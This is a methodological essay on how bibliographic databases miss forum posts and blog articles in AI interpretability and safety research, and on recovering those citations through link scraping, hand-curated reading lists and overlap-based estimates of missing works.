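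They offer two reassurances. The first is that the set of papers is very large, but that doesn't help with a kind of work that the sampling rule mostly excludes. The second is a better argument, that survey respondents named some of the missing papers and blog posts.

The survey invited respondents to list up to five works that had influenced their own, by title or web address. Respondents named 29 works more than once. The appendix gives the themes of these works but not their titles, so readers can't count the blog posts among them. Five of the 29 were about mechanistic interpretability and five about interventions, in which researchers change something inside a model to see what happens. Neither theme is among the most common in the 50 most cited interpretability papers, where analysis, evaluation and explainability appear most often. Probing, which tests what information a model's activations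 contain, is common in both lists.

In their discussion of influential papers, Mosbach and colleagues include only one clearly informal work, the 2021 Thread article by Elhage and colleagues. They credit it with the metaphor of components reading from and writing to a "residual stream". The article probably came from their survey, since their list of the 50 most cited papers seems to include only ACL and EMNLP papers. They also praise a paper on a circuit in GPT-2 and another on editing facts stored in a model, both from machine learning conferences that the study also left out. Some of the difference between the two lists therefore comes from missing conferences rather than missing blogs.

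The survey captures informal work in another way that Mosbach and colleagues don't mention. They asked how often respondents use interpretability concepts in their daily work, and gave five examples. Two of these, the residual stream and induction heads, come from Thread articles. The typical respondent outside the field answered "sometimes", and some of the concepts these respondents use must have been first published on the web.

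But the survey is a weak substitute for data on the posts themselves. Mosbach and colleagues asked for "papers", which may have discouraged people from naming posts, and their analysis excluded any post that only one person named. They advertised the survey on NLP mailing lists, social media and their own networks, and 61% of respondents did not work on interpretability. The respondents can say whether a Thread article reached NLP, but they are less likely to know which forum posts influenced that article. Their answers also add no links to the citation graph, so the betweenness scores stay the same however many posts people name.

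### Which results survive

Including forum posts would not change the finding that other tracks cite interpretability papers, because the 1,437 citations from those tracks would remain. Forum posts would mostly add citations from inside the field, and it would take 591 of these to lower the outside share from 63% to half. That many seems unlikely for ACL and EMNLP papers, since NLP researchers were complaining at the time that the newer community ignored their work.

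The survey results also hold, because they don't depend on a database. The finding that 28 of the most cited papers elsewhere owed little to interpretability probably holds too, because the examples Mosbach and colleagues give date from 2018 to 2021, and the Thread only began in December 2021.

The betweenness result holds only for the network of ACL and EMNLP papers, so it doesn't show that these papers are central to interpretability as a whole. Adding the posts could raise or lower their scores. A paper's score would fall if a post offered a shorter route between two papers that it had linked, and would rise if a post connected it to a new group of works.

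The list of the most cited interpretability papers is the least reliable result for judging what shaped the field, because Thread articles couldn't appear on it, no matter how many people cited them.

### Three newer studies of AI safety

Two recent studies measure the distance between AI safety, which focuses on keeping capable systems under control, and AI ethics, which focuses on fairness, accountability and present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines who writes papers with whom, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines whether papers in one field discuss the other. A third study, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), examines what researchers mean by "values" when they try to align AI with human values.

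| Study | Source of the data | Sampling rule | Forum posts | Conclusion most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues | Semantic Scholar | ACL and EMNLP papers, plus works one citation away | Only if they have a record and a link to one of those papers | Which interpretability works matter most |
| Roytburg and Miller | ACL Anthology and DBLP, two computing bibliographies | 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, chosen by keywords and a language model | Left out, as are preprints | A few authors hold the two fields together |
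| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Conference proceedings, an earlier dataset and lab websites | All papers from two ethics conferences; a hand-assembled safety collection | Mostly left out | Ethics papers are more confrontational |
| Smart and colleagues | Semantic Scholar, ranked by Google Scholar citations | 94 value-alignment papers that cite at least one of four chosen papers | Only if the database has read their references | Most alignment work equates values with preferences |

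Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Because citation data are noisy, they measured co-authorship instead, which means unmatched references can't have caused this result. But they left out authors with only one paper in their collection, so a safety researcher with ten forum posts and one conference paper would be missing from the network. Posts co-written by safety researchers would mostly add collaborations within safety, so including them might well widen the measured divide.

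A bigger problem with the claim that a few authors hold the two fields together is that the concentration comes mostly from a few people having a great many co-authors, and very little from the divide itself. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. By the study's keyword scores, 51% of the authors in the network had worked on both topics. Even a few jointly written posts could create new routes between the fields, so the exact role of the top 1% is especially uncertain.

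Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh knew that much safety research appears outside journals and conferences, and cite Kirchner and colleagues (2022) on this. They therefore added preprints from the websites of 35 labs and research groups and from individual researchers. Forum posts seem to have entered the collection only by accident. One of their example citations, which they drew at random from the collection, is the Alignment Forum post on causal scrubbing, probably included because Redwood Research, the lab behind it, was on their list. Their bibliography gives no author for the post. Roytburg and Miller also cite an Alignment Forum post but list the forum itself as the author, so neither entry would help anyone trying to add forum authors to a network.

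Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read each paper and score how much it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' concerns. They found that 95.4% of papers scored low on both scales, which they call disengagement. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the label also covers a paper on noisy training data that never mentions AI ethics. Adding about 210 forum posts that engaged seriously with the other field would only lower the share to 90%, so the general picture is fairly robust.

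The comparison between the fields is much more sensitive to missing posts. In collections of almost equal size, 26 ethics papers directly confronted AI safety, while six safety papers confronted AI ethics. Adding 20 confrontational posts by safety researchers would make the numbers equal. People may also save their harshest criticism for places without reviewers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that they may have missed activity on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

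Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the papers in their sample never define values and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. They started from four influential papers, all about training models on human feedback, and used Semantic Scholar to find papers on value alignment that cite them. They then ranked the 576 results by citations and kept 94 after reading.

This method favours the 82% result, because papers that cite work on learning from preferences are likely to use preferences too. A philosophical forum essay about what human values are has little reason to cite any of the four. Even if it did, Semantic Scholar would probably not link the citation if the page had no PDF, and ranking by citations would make the essay less likely to be included. The 79% result is less vulnerable to the missing posts, but pairs of annotators agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined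 values. The results still describe much of the widely cited technical literature, but they are weak evidence about alignment research as a whole.

### Two communities studying the same models

Interpretability has its own divide, between academic NLP researchers and people who came to the subject through AI safety. NLP researchers were already analyzing the insides of language models in 2016, and started a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how mechanistic interpretability began separately, in the study of image-recognition networks, where it was a real departure from the usual methods of highlighting the pixels that mattered most to a decision. Around 2021 its researchers moved to language models, where NLP researchers had similar goals and methods, but they mostly did not join the NLP community.

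NLP researchers and forum researchers published in different places. Many NLP researchers did not know the forum community existed, and forum researchers may have mistaken their silence for a lack of interest. Some people in the safety community also argued against publishing at all, because they feared the findings would speed up dangerous AI.

As mechanistic researchers began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that newcomers were rediscovering known results. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, said one paper failed to engage with about five years of relevant work. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which parts matter, is an example of misplaced credit. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability traced it to a 2022 paper, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two groups had applied it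 to neural networks in 2020.

These complaints come from people who had read the papers, so database errors can't explain them. But they are a small collection of social media posts, written mostly by one side, so they can't show how common the problem was. By 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe saw signs that the groups were coming together, although mechanistic researchers still preferred machine learning conferences and new workshops to NLP venues.

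### How much of a divide could the database create?

Missing posts would distort any estimate of how far apart the two groups are that relies on citation counts. Suppose there are 100 citation links: 40 between academic works, 40 between forum works and 20 between the two groups. The database holds all the academic works and a random half of the forum works, and matches every reference it can. On average, it would record all 40 links between academic works, but only 10 of the 40 between forum works and 10 of the 20 between the groups.

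| | True figure | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Links between academic works | 40 | 40 |
| Links between the groups | 20 | 10 |
| Links between forum works | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all links that cross the divide | 20% | 17% |
| Share of links involving academic works that cross it | 33% | 20% |
| Share of links involving forum works that cross it | 33% | 50% |

The overall divide looks only slightly wider than it is, but the academic group now seems much more closed than the forum group, even though the two were equally closed to begin with. A real database could exaggerate this difference further, because forum works with a formal copy are probably more likely than other posts to cite academic papers.

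The two measured divides between AI safety and AI ethics were not calculated from citation links, so missing database records can't explain them. They are uncertain because they depend on which works the researchers chose and how they labelled them. For the divide within interpretability, a fairer comparison would use papers from both groups at the same conference and check the reference lists by hand. If mechanistic researchers still cited much less of the earlier NLP work on the same topics, missing database records could not be the reason.

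## Recovering citations by scraping links

Most of the missing citation links still exist in the documents themselves, as web addresses and titles. Link scraping uses a program to collect them and build a citation network. It doesn't depend on DOIs or on which sites a database indexes. Cleaning the results is the hard part, because one work can have half a dozen addresses, and a web page can contain many links unrelated to its author's sources.

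### The procedure

A careful version has six steps:

1. Choose the papers and posts to include, and download them. A work outside this collection can still receive links, but its own references will be missing, like those of a cited-only record.
2. Extract the addresses and titles that each document refers to.
3. Reduce variant addresses to one per work.
4. Join posts to their formal copies.
5. Store each link with its date, its type and the two works it connects.
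6. Check random samples by hand to estimate precision (the share of stored links that are correct) and recall (the share of real links that the program found).

For arXiv papers, the best source of references is usually the LaTeX, the marked-up text used to produce the PDF. If it comes with a .bbl file, a scraper should use that, because it normally lists only the works the paper cites, while a .bib file may be an author's whole reference library. If there is only a PDF, GROBID can read the reference list, and the PDF's clickable links often preserve addresses that break across two lines on the page. Web pages keep their links in the HTML, so the scraper should read that rather than a plain-text copy.

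Some of the address cleaning in step 3 is trivial. For example, an arXiv paper has one address for its abstract and another for its PDF, and both contain the same number. But programs that tidy addresses also often delete everything after a # sign, because that part usually marks a place on the page. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, it may be the only part that identifies a result. Olah's 2023 note on weight superposition is a section of a monthly update, and the note's address is the update's address plus a # and the section name. Deleting that ending would combine the citations of every result in the update.

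Forum posts are easier because each LessWrong post has an ID in its address, a string of letters and digits. The Alignment Forum uses the same ID for the same post, and so does GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong with a different design, so the program can ignore the site and the title and keep only the ID. But LessWrong also lets people open a post as part of a series, and then the address contains the series ID followed by the post ID. A program that keeps the first ID it finds will merge the whole series into one work.

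The ID rule fails for the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, because the forum assigns its own IDs. For example, the 2026 post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* has different IDs on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Comparing the exact text doesn't work either, because the footnotes have different numbers in the two versions. The program has to compare titles, authors and dates, which is less certain.

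### Six references to one work

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) built an early collection of research on AI alignment and described it in *Researching Alignment Research*. Their own paper happens to be an awkward case for steps 3 and 4. They put the full version on arXiv in June 2022 and an abridged version on the forums, where it is called *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*. In the forum post, they ask readers to cite the paper under a third title, *Understanding AI alignment research*. The volunteers who took over the dataset recommend the same title but give the wrong arXiv number. A scraper could therefore meet at least six forms of reference:

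| Form of the reference | What it contains | How to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the Alignment Forum | Post ID and shortened title | Keep the ID |
| Link to LessWrong | The same ID | Keep the ID |
| Link to GreaterWrong | The same ID, then a second ID in place of the title | Keep the first ID |
| Reference to the arXiv paper | arXiv number and the first title | Use the number, then join the paper to the post |
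| Citation recommended in the forum post | The same arXiv number and the third title | Use the number, and save the new title |
| Citation recommended with the dataset | The third title and a wrong number | Reject the number and use the saved title |

The last reference is the hardest. The first four digits of an arXiv number give the year and month, and in this one the month would be 22, so a program that checks the format can reject the number. That leaves the title, which isn't the title of the arXiv paper or of the forum post. The program can identify the work only if it has already saved this title from the recommended citation in the forum post. It should therefore save every title it finds for a work, even those that look like mistakes.

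It isn't always obvious what counts as the same work. Kirchner and colleagues' forum post is a shortened paper, while Anthropic's companion post to the global-workspace article is a summary for general readers. Pooling the citations seems reasonable in both cases, provided the program also records which version each link points to, so that anyone who disagrees can separate them. In doubtful cases it is better to keep two records and mark them as possible versions of one work, because merging two records later is much easier than splitting one.

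### Links out of posts

Scraping only formal papers would miss every link that starts in a post. In the earlier eight-document example, it would recover the papers' citations of the two posts, but it couldn't trace H back to A, because every route between them includes at least one link from a post.

Thread articles can come with a BibTeX file of references, but the file may list works the article doesn't draw on. The file for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is very long and appears to include entries left over from earlier articles, such as a paper on predicting heart disease from photographs of the retina and a 1991 classification of computer input devices. Neither seems relevant to an article about reportable concepts in Claude. A scraper that turned the whole file into citation links would probably add many false ones.

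Pages based on Distill's template mark each citation with an HTML tag that contains the short key of a BibTeX entry. The program can collect the keys from these tags and discard all the other entries. It can't do this from a plain-text copy of the workspace article, which has lost the citation marks.

The remaining entries still need cleaning. The file lists a paper on the unreliability of saliency methods twice, once as a 2017 preprint and once as a 2019 book chapter. An entry's arXiv number may be in the journal name, the web address, a separate field or a note. Some entries, including a 2025 conference paper on sparse autoencoders, have no web address or identifier.

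One of the DOIs is also wrong. The entry for PatternNet, a 2017 paper on explaining image classifiers, has the DOI of a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus. That paper is the next entry in the file and has no DOI of its own, so presumably somebody pasted the DOI one entry too high. A program that gives identifiers priority over titles would store a citation of the wrong paper, and the link would look normal. Checking that each DOI matches its title is worth the work of looking them all up.

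Forum pages have the opposite problem, with plenty of working links but several kinds on the same page. nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, has at least three:

| Place on the page | Example | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| The post itself | A notebook that nostalgebraist added on 17 May 2021 | A link from the post, dated 2021 |
| A reader's comment | An earlier paper on BERT with essentially the same technique | A link from the comment |
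| The automatic list of mentions | 64 posts and 12 comments that link to the post | Links to the post, each with its own date |

LessWrong's software generates a list of mentions for a post, which the site calls pingbacks. A crude scraper that treated every link on the page as a reference would record a 2020 post as citing 76 other items, some of them from 2026. Comparing dates easily catches this error.

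The comment is more misleading. A reader found that the BERT paper had come out a few months before the post and suggested that people cite both. Because the dates are in the right order, a link from the post to the paper would look plausible. But nostalgebraist wrote that they had not seen the observation anywhere else, so the link would record an influence that apparently never existed. The comment is still worth recording as a separate link because the BERT paper, like Yun and colleagues' 2021 paper on sparse coding, is an academic predecessor that the usual forum history leaves out.

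The pingback list is also a convenient test of the scraper. If a collection is supposed to include all of LessWrong, the scraper should find the same posts independently, and any it misses indicate a fault. However, the list counts one annotated reading list twice, because it was posted on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, fifteen minutes apart, in October 2022. It also leaves out formal papers. The reader who pointed out the BERT paper guessed that the logit lens post was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature, and wished that someone had the statistics. Scraping the reference lists of papers would show whether that guess is right.

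### Existing collections

Several people have already collected the documents, which is the first step, and some have gone further. Kirchner and colleagues downloaded forum posts through GreaterWrong and used GROBID to read PDFs. They also followed references between papers by gathering the arXiv papers that their core papers cite, but they didn't analyze the links between posts.

Their experience shows how an incomplete collection at the first step can produce a false trend. When they counted alignment papers on arXiv by year, the number seemed to fall in recent years, which surprised them. They had started with a bibliography from early 2020 and suspected that they had missed newer papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers that these cite, ran it on everything in arXiv's main AI category, and added the papers that scored above 75%. With those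 papers included, the count rose rapidly instead. A link network built on the original collection would have missed the same papers.

Kirchner and colleagues also concluded that research on the conceptual foundations of alignment, most of it on the Alignment Forum, was largely disconnected from more applied work. They based this on the similarity of titles and abstracts. But two groups can write about different subjects and still use each other's results, so a network of links would be a separate and probably better test of whether the groups were isolated.

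Their collection grew into the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which volunteers at StampyAI, a group that answers questions about AI safety, maintain on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. A 2024 copy had 14,271 documents from arXiv, YouTube, selected posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and 17 blogs and websites, including the Transformer Circuits Thread. Each entry has the document's full text and web address, and some have a DOI, a modification date or a list of titles from the bibliography. The dataset has no field for outgoing links, so a user who wants the citation network has to match the bibliography titles where they exist and return to the original pages for the rest.

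StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* is also old. In an August 2024 copy of its file history, the latest upload was from nine months earlier. Someone who works on the dataset confirmed in 2026 that the Hugging Face copy was out of date and recommended using the collection code instead. That code didn't collect comments, so it would have missed the comment about the BERT paper.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a newer collection of almost 4,000 papers. The author asked Claude to find AI safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350. The author then gathered the roughly 8,000 papers that cite at least three of these, and Claude read around 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety. The author acknowledges that this method underrepresents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version, and was working on adding them with StampyAI's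 code.

Readers soon noticed that the collection had nothing from Distill, although Distill articles have DOIs, and that it lacked two Thread articles. The author said that most of the Thread had arXiv copies and was already included. A former member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that they had overlooked these copies because the copies had almost no citations. Presumably authors cite the web versions instead. If so, ranking Thread articles by their arXiv citations will make them look almost unused, and the only way to avoid this is to join the versions in step 4.

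LessWrong records the links between its posts to generate pingback lists. In *2022 and all time posts by pingback count*, a member of the site's team used this data to rank the posts of 2022 by the total karma, or points, of everything that linked to them. Interpretability posts near the top included Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data, at seventh, and Redwood Research's post on causal scrubbing at 21st.

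The interim report on sparse autoencoders by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge isn't among the 100 posts listed, although it prompted one of the best-known lines of work in the field. Part of the reason may be that it came out in December 2022 and the ranking was probably made only about a year later, for LessWrong's vote on 2022 posts. But the ranking also excludes links from outside the forums, so it misses Cunningham and colleagues' acknowledgement of the report, which is in an arXiv paper. Counting only forum links leaves out citations in papers, the reverse of the gap in Semantic Scholar.

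### Errors and gaps in a scraped network

Anyone who builds a network this way should report its precision and recall, which need different samples. To measure precision, a researcher can draw stored links at random and check each one against the documents. If 190 out of 200 are right, precision is about 95%, and the true figure is plausibly between 91% and 97%. It makes sense to measure precision separately for papers, Thread articles and forum posts, since the program extracts their links in different ways.

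To measure recall, someone has to read a random set of documents and list every reference by hand, because a sample of stored links can't show which ones are missing. If they find 300 references and the program found 255 of them, recall is 85%. This estimate is less certain than it would be if errors were independent, because they come in clusters. For example, the program can miss a whole bibliography when it can't read one PDF.

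Errors compound along a lineage. If the program finds each link with 85% probability, it finds all four links of a four-link path only 52% of the time. If 95% of stored links are correct, a stored four-link path is entirely correct about 81% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent. Alternative routes between two works would help make up for missing links, but they would also give wrong links more chances to create a false ancestor.

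Several kinds of error are hard to avoid.

Some references have no URL, such as the short citation that Elhage and colleagues suggest for their 2021 Thread article. For these, the scraper has to match titles, just as a database does. But the scraper can also easily find references that title matching would miss. For example, one of the reference lists sampled earlier gives a URL but no title for *Towards Monosemanticity*.

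Language models may well handle irregular references, such as the footnote "see nostalgebraist's post on this", better than older software. But a model may fill in a missing title or address from memory and get it wrong. To catch these errors, the program can accept an address only if it occurs in the original document, and look up any title the model supplies. It still needs the hand-checked samples, because a model can also match a reference to the wrong one of two real works.

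Links break or change. The workspace article's BibTeX file gives the 2015 address of a Google blog post on "inceptionism", an early method for visualizing what a network has learned, but Google has since moved its research blog. *A starter kit for rationality space* is an interactive map of LessWrong from when the site had 31,260 posts, and its developer expected to do a lot of work on broken links. A scraper should save the title and a copy of each page when it first finds a link, and try a web archive when an old address fails.

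A working link can also lead to code that has become outdated. A reader commented on the logit lens post that changes to a widely used software library had affected nostalgebraist's notebook. The link is still good evidence that the post refers to the notebook, but a historian may have to repair the code before rerunning the original experiment.

Authors edit their posts, so a link may be newer than the post that contains it. If a program gave every link its post's publication date, it would date the logit lens post's link to its second notebook to August 2020, nearly nine months before nostalgebraist announced the notebook. nostalgebraist dated that edit, but not an earlier one that added a new section. A modification date, such as the one in StampyAI's dataset, shows only that something on the page changed. For undated edits, the program can visit the page regularly and record when it first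 finds each link. The dates of links added before the first visit will stay uncertain unless an archive holds earlier versions of the page.

Some sites, such as Google Scholar, discourage scraping. arXiv offers bulk downloads of papers and their source files, so citations in formal papers are relatively easy to collect. For forums and company blogs, a researcher has to check each site's current rules and limit how often they send requests. Publishing the list of links would save others from repeating the downloads, and the file would be much smaller than a copy of all the text.

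### Is a hyperlink a citation?

The most serious objection to link scraping is that a hyperlink is not equivalent to a citation. A link takes little effort to add, and forum authors use links to explain a term, recommend reading or point to their own earlier posts. They also link mostly to pages on the same forum. A post with 76 incoming links may therefore have much less influence than a paper with 76 citations.

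The logit lens list partly supports this objection. Its 64 posts include an application to a research training programme, a podcast transcript, a review of the forum's posts from 2020 and three copies or versions of the same reading list. None of these six is likely to build on the method. One of the 12 comments is on a fundraising appeal. But the list also includes Minder and colleagues' study of fine-tuned models, which uses the logit lens to interpret its results, a use as strong as any journal citation.

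Self-links are another problem. Nine of the top 100 posts in the pingback ranking belong to one series on brain-like AI, and posts in a series naturally link to each other. A reader commented that the list would look quite different without self-citations, and that their own posts would probably all disappear. The LessWrong team member who made the ranking disagreed that this was a flaw, arguing that a popular follow-up is a useful signal about the original post even if the same person wrote both. That seems fair if the purpose is to find good posts to read, but it is a poor reason to count self-links as evidence of influence on other people.

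Formal citations have similar weaknesses, though. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, for example, cites a 2022 article for a concept that dates from 2026. In *What holds AI safety together*, two social science PhD students study 200 papers. They seriously considered citation analysis but used co-authorship instead, because a citation's meaning is much more ambiguous and because they couldn't find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for age in a field that moves so quickly through posts and preprints. Both difficulties also apply to hyperlinks, probably more strongly.

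On the forums, a link may be the only acknowledgement a source gets, as in testingthewaters' reply to Goodfire. A rule that excluded hyperlinks would also exclude that reply's citations, and with them much of the published argument about neurons.

The best remedy is to store the type of each link in the network and decide later which types to count. At a minimum, the types should be entries in a formal paper's reference list, links in the text of a post, links in comments, and links in newsletters or reading lists. Self-links also need a label, which requires knowing when a pseudonym and a real name belong to the same person. Several links from one document to the same work should count once.

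It makes sense to count only citations from formal papers. This measures a blog post the same way as a journal article, and nobody can dismiss the result as forum chatter. A statement such as "40 papers cite this post" is easy to understand and check. Links from posts can go in a separate column.

The same restriction would ruin lineage tracing, which needs the links from posts, even if many are casual. But tracing a lineage involves far fewer links than counting citations for a whole field, so a person can read the sentence around each link on a path and decide whether the author used the earlier work or only mentioned it. With thousands of links, a language model could make a first pass, as a trained model already labels the citations in Semantic Scholar.

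One reader of the pingback ranking suggested computing something like PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. PageRank gives more weight to links from pages that themselves receive many well-weighted links. This would reduce the effect of links from posts that nobody else links to, but it wouldn't remove the community bias, because a group of popular authors who link to each other can raise all their scores together. For questions about influence outside the forum, references from formal papers remain the safer evidence.

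## Bibliographies built by hand

A scraper can collect only the links that authors included, and it collects passing mentions along with work the authors drew on. People who know the field have also listed its literature by hand, and several of their lists include informal work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a formal review from 2024, noted that the most accessible introductions to the subject, including several by Neel Nanda, were scattered across blogs and lists.

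Nanda has published two annotated reading lists, the first in October 2022. The second, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024), is for newcomers who want to catch up quickly. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) is closer to a library catalogue. It covers research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, and one of its purposes was to help donors compare research organizations.

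An annual series of "shallow reviews" sorts technical AI safety work into research agendas and links to papers and posts under each one. It began in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* and continued with *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). The latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers the year to 30 November 2025. On that edition's website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists the forum post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* alongside two papers.

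Forum tags are much looser. LessWrong readers tag posts by subject, and each tag has its own page. The page for "Transformer Circuits" shows 15 posts and has no description of what belongs there.

| List | Who decides | What gets in | Size | Informal items | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, second version | Nanda | Favourite papers for a newcomer with little time | About 40 works | At least 12 | Overdue for an update, according to Nanda |
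| Riedel and Deibel | The two compilers, with corrections from organizations | Research motivated by TAI safety and written for researchers; posts must also be notable | About 930 items | 358 web items (38%), including 161 forum posts | Public snapshot from December 2020 |
| Shallow reviews | A small team, with outside reviewers | Papers and posts on technical AI safety | About 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025 | No published figure | Yearly so far |
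| Transformer Circuits tag | Forum readers | Any post that readers tag | 15 posts | All | Whenever a reader adds a post |

The 12 works counted from Nanda's list are those that first came out on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a forum, or a company or personal site, even if they now have a formal copy.

### What a curator can add

Someone who knows the work can connect a post to its paper even when the titles and authors differ. In his list, for example, Nanda recommends the original blog posts about a network trained on the board game Othello and links to the later paper, which has a different title. He notes that the paper is more rigorous but perhaps less useful for teaching.

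Curators don't always remove duplicates. Arb Research lists Anthropic's study of AI models as insider threats twice under one heading, and the two entries differ only in capitalization.

Curators can also record connections that are missing from reference lists. Researchers had reported "anti-induction heads" and "negative name movers", two kinds of component in language models that seemed to work against the right answer. Nanda explains that both stop the model from repeating a word that appeared earlier in the text, which their names don't suggest. Another note explains that a Google DeepMind study of how models store facts doesn't use sparse autoencoders because the team did the work before the method became popular, so a historian shouldn't infer anything from the missing citation.

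Such notes are one person's judgment. Nanda thinks nothing important has properly built on the 2022 induction heads article or on Nanda's own study of grokking. When a commenter suggested a paper that had built on the grokking study, Nanda called it nice but not important enough, and added that fewer than half the works on the list would meet that standard. A lineage study would still have to record the suggested paper.

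People compiling a bibliography by hand can also leave out trivial posts. Riedel and Deibel set a very low bar for papers but accept a post only if it is notable in the community. They couldn't list every post, but they didn't want to leave out influential ones that were never formally published. Arb Research first used software to gather more than 3,000 links and a language model to filter them. This left systematic gaps, so the team went through the filtered links by hand and added many more.

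Including posts can reverse a finding. Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical papers from AI safety organizations in 2019 and 50 in 2020, a drop they couldn't explain. Across all organizations, the count fell less, from 92 to 82, and when they included web content, it rose from 125 to 161. They don't put much weight on the rise either, because they chose posts haphazardly and a typical post represents less research than a typical paper.

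### Taste, age and cost

Nanda warns readers that the list favours recent work and Nanda's own, and that it doesn't necessarily credit whoever came first. Nine of its roughly 40 works came from Nanda's students in MATS, a research mentoring programme, and at least six more came from Nanda or Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. That's fine for a list of favourites, but it makes for a poor history. The part on sparse autoencoders starts with *Towards Monosemanticity*, from October 2023, and omits the three earliest works in the lineage traced above: the 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues, the 2022 interim report, and Cunningham and colleagues' paper.

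The forum tag is even more lopsided, since Nanda wrote or co-wrote 12 of its 15 posts.

A bibliography with a written inclusion rule can still omit work that belongs in the history. Riedel and Deibel exclude papers that researchers would probably have written even without concerns about TAI. This rule makes sense for donors who want to support safety research, but it would presumably exclude Yun and colleagues' paper too. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* searched conferences and arXiv for work that never reaches the forums, but still warned that academic research was hard to find.

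Lists also go out of date. Nanda spent five to ten hours on the second list and thought a year of use justified the effort. About eighteen months after publishing it, though, Nanda wrote that it "direly needs an update". Riedel and Deibel suggested that a graduate student could maintain their database for a year as a side project. A reader later asked whether they planned an update, and nobody answered under the post.

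Riedel and Deibel's catalogue was also weakest for the newest work. Organizations had not yet heard about some of their own researchers' papers, and the review articles the two searched could include only work that was already out when they were written.

Better software may not reduce the work much. Riedel and Deibel could turn a DOI into a full reference with one click, and spent most of their effort classifying papers and writing to authors. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in the 2025 review, twice as long as the previous team. It estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year, and expects a list this detailed to eventually become too much work to make by hand, even with help from language models.

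Language models can also introduce errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company in the 2025 review, pointed out that three titles in its entry were invented, although their links led to real work with other names. The entry also listed a critique that didn't exist, with an obvious placeholder for its link. A program that matched works by title could have created three false records, but matching by link would have identified the three real works correctly.

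### Estimating what two lists both miss

The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many works are on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ works and share m of them:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one curator lists 60 works and another lists 80, with 40 in common. The first curator found half of the works on the second list. If that curator also found half of all the works that exist, the total is 120. The two lists together contain 60 + 80 − 40 = 100 different works, so about 20 are missing. With numbers this small, chance alone could plausibly put the number missing anywhere from about 5 to 35.

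The calculation assumes that a work on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when curators read the same forums and newsletters, because they tend to find and miss the same works. Suppose there are 160 works. Independent lists of 60 and 80 would share about 30, and the formula would correctly give a total of 160. If the curators' shared reading raises the overlap to 40, the formula gives 120. The two lists together would contain 100 works, so the curators would think they had missed 20 when they had missed 60.

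The existing lists are far from independent. The 2024 shallow review includes Nanda's second list among its interpretability links. Riedel and Deibel took papers from earlier reviews and a newsletter, and Arb Research thanks both Riedel and Nanda for help with the 2025 edition. Curators who have never met are also likely to list the same famous works, and both kinds of overlap make the estimate too low.

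Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the curators fail to notice that five posts on one list are the same works as five papers on the other, the overlap falls from 40 to 35 and the estimate rises to 137. The two curators also need to use the same inclusion rule, because a list of forum posts and a list of conference papers would overlap very little even if each were nearly complete. Nanda's list isn't suitable for this calculation because Nanda may have left out works after reading and disliking them.

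When the curators have similar reading habits, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. Pairing a forum regular with an academic NLP researcher should help. The estimate can then be checked against a third source, such as the works named in Mosbach and colleagues' survey or a scraped collection like the AI Alignment Research Dataset. In the example, 20 of the estimated 120 works are missing from both lists, so about a sixth of the eligible works in the third source should be new to both curators. If half are new, the estimate is much too low.

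### A protocol for tracing one lineage

None of these lists is designed to show which work led to which, so a lineage study needs its own list, which can be fairly small. If two curators each spend two hours per work, a list of 30 works would take 120 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work for one person.

The curators should start with a written inclusion rule. They could begin with the newest work and add any document that a listed work builds on or acknowledges as a predecessor, then do the same for each addition. A separate label could cover independent precursors, such as the BERT paper that a reader mentioned under the logit lens post. Outlet, motivation and citation count should not affect inclusion, so that a forum post has the same chance as a workshop paper. The curators should also try the rule on a few dozen documents and rewrite any part they interpret differently.

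The two curators should search separately, since the estimate of missing works depends on it. They can then combine everything they found, including doubtful cases, and each decide independently which documents meet the rule. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading here, because two people who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

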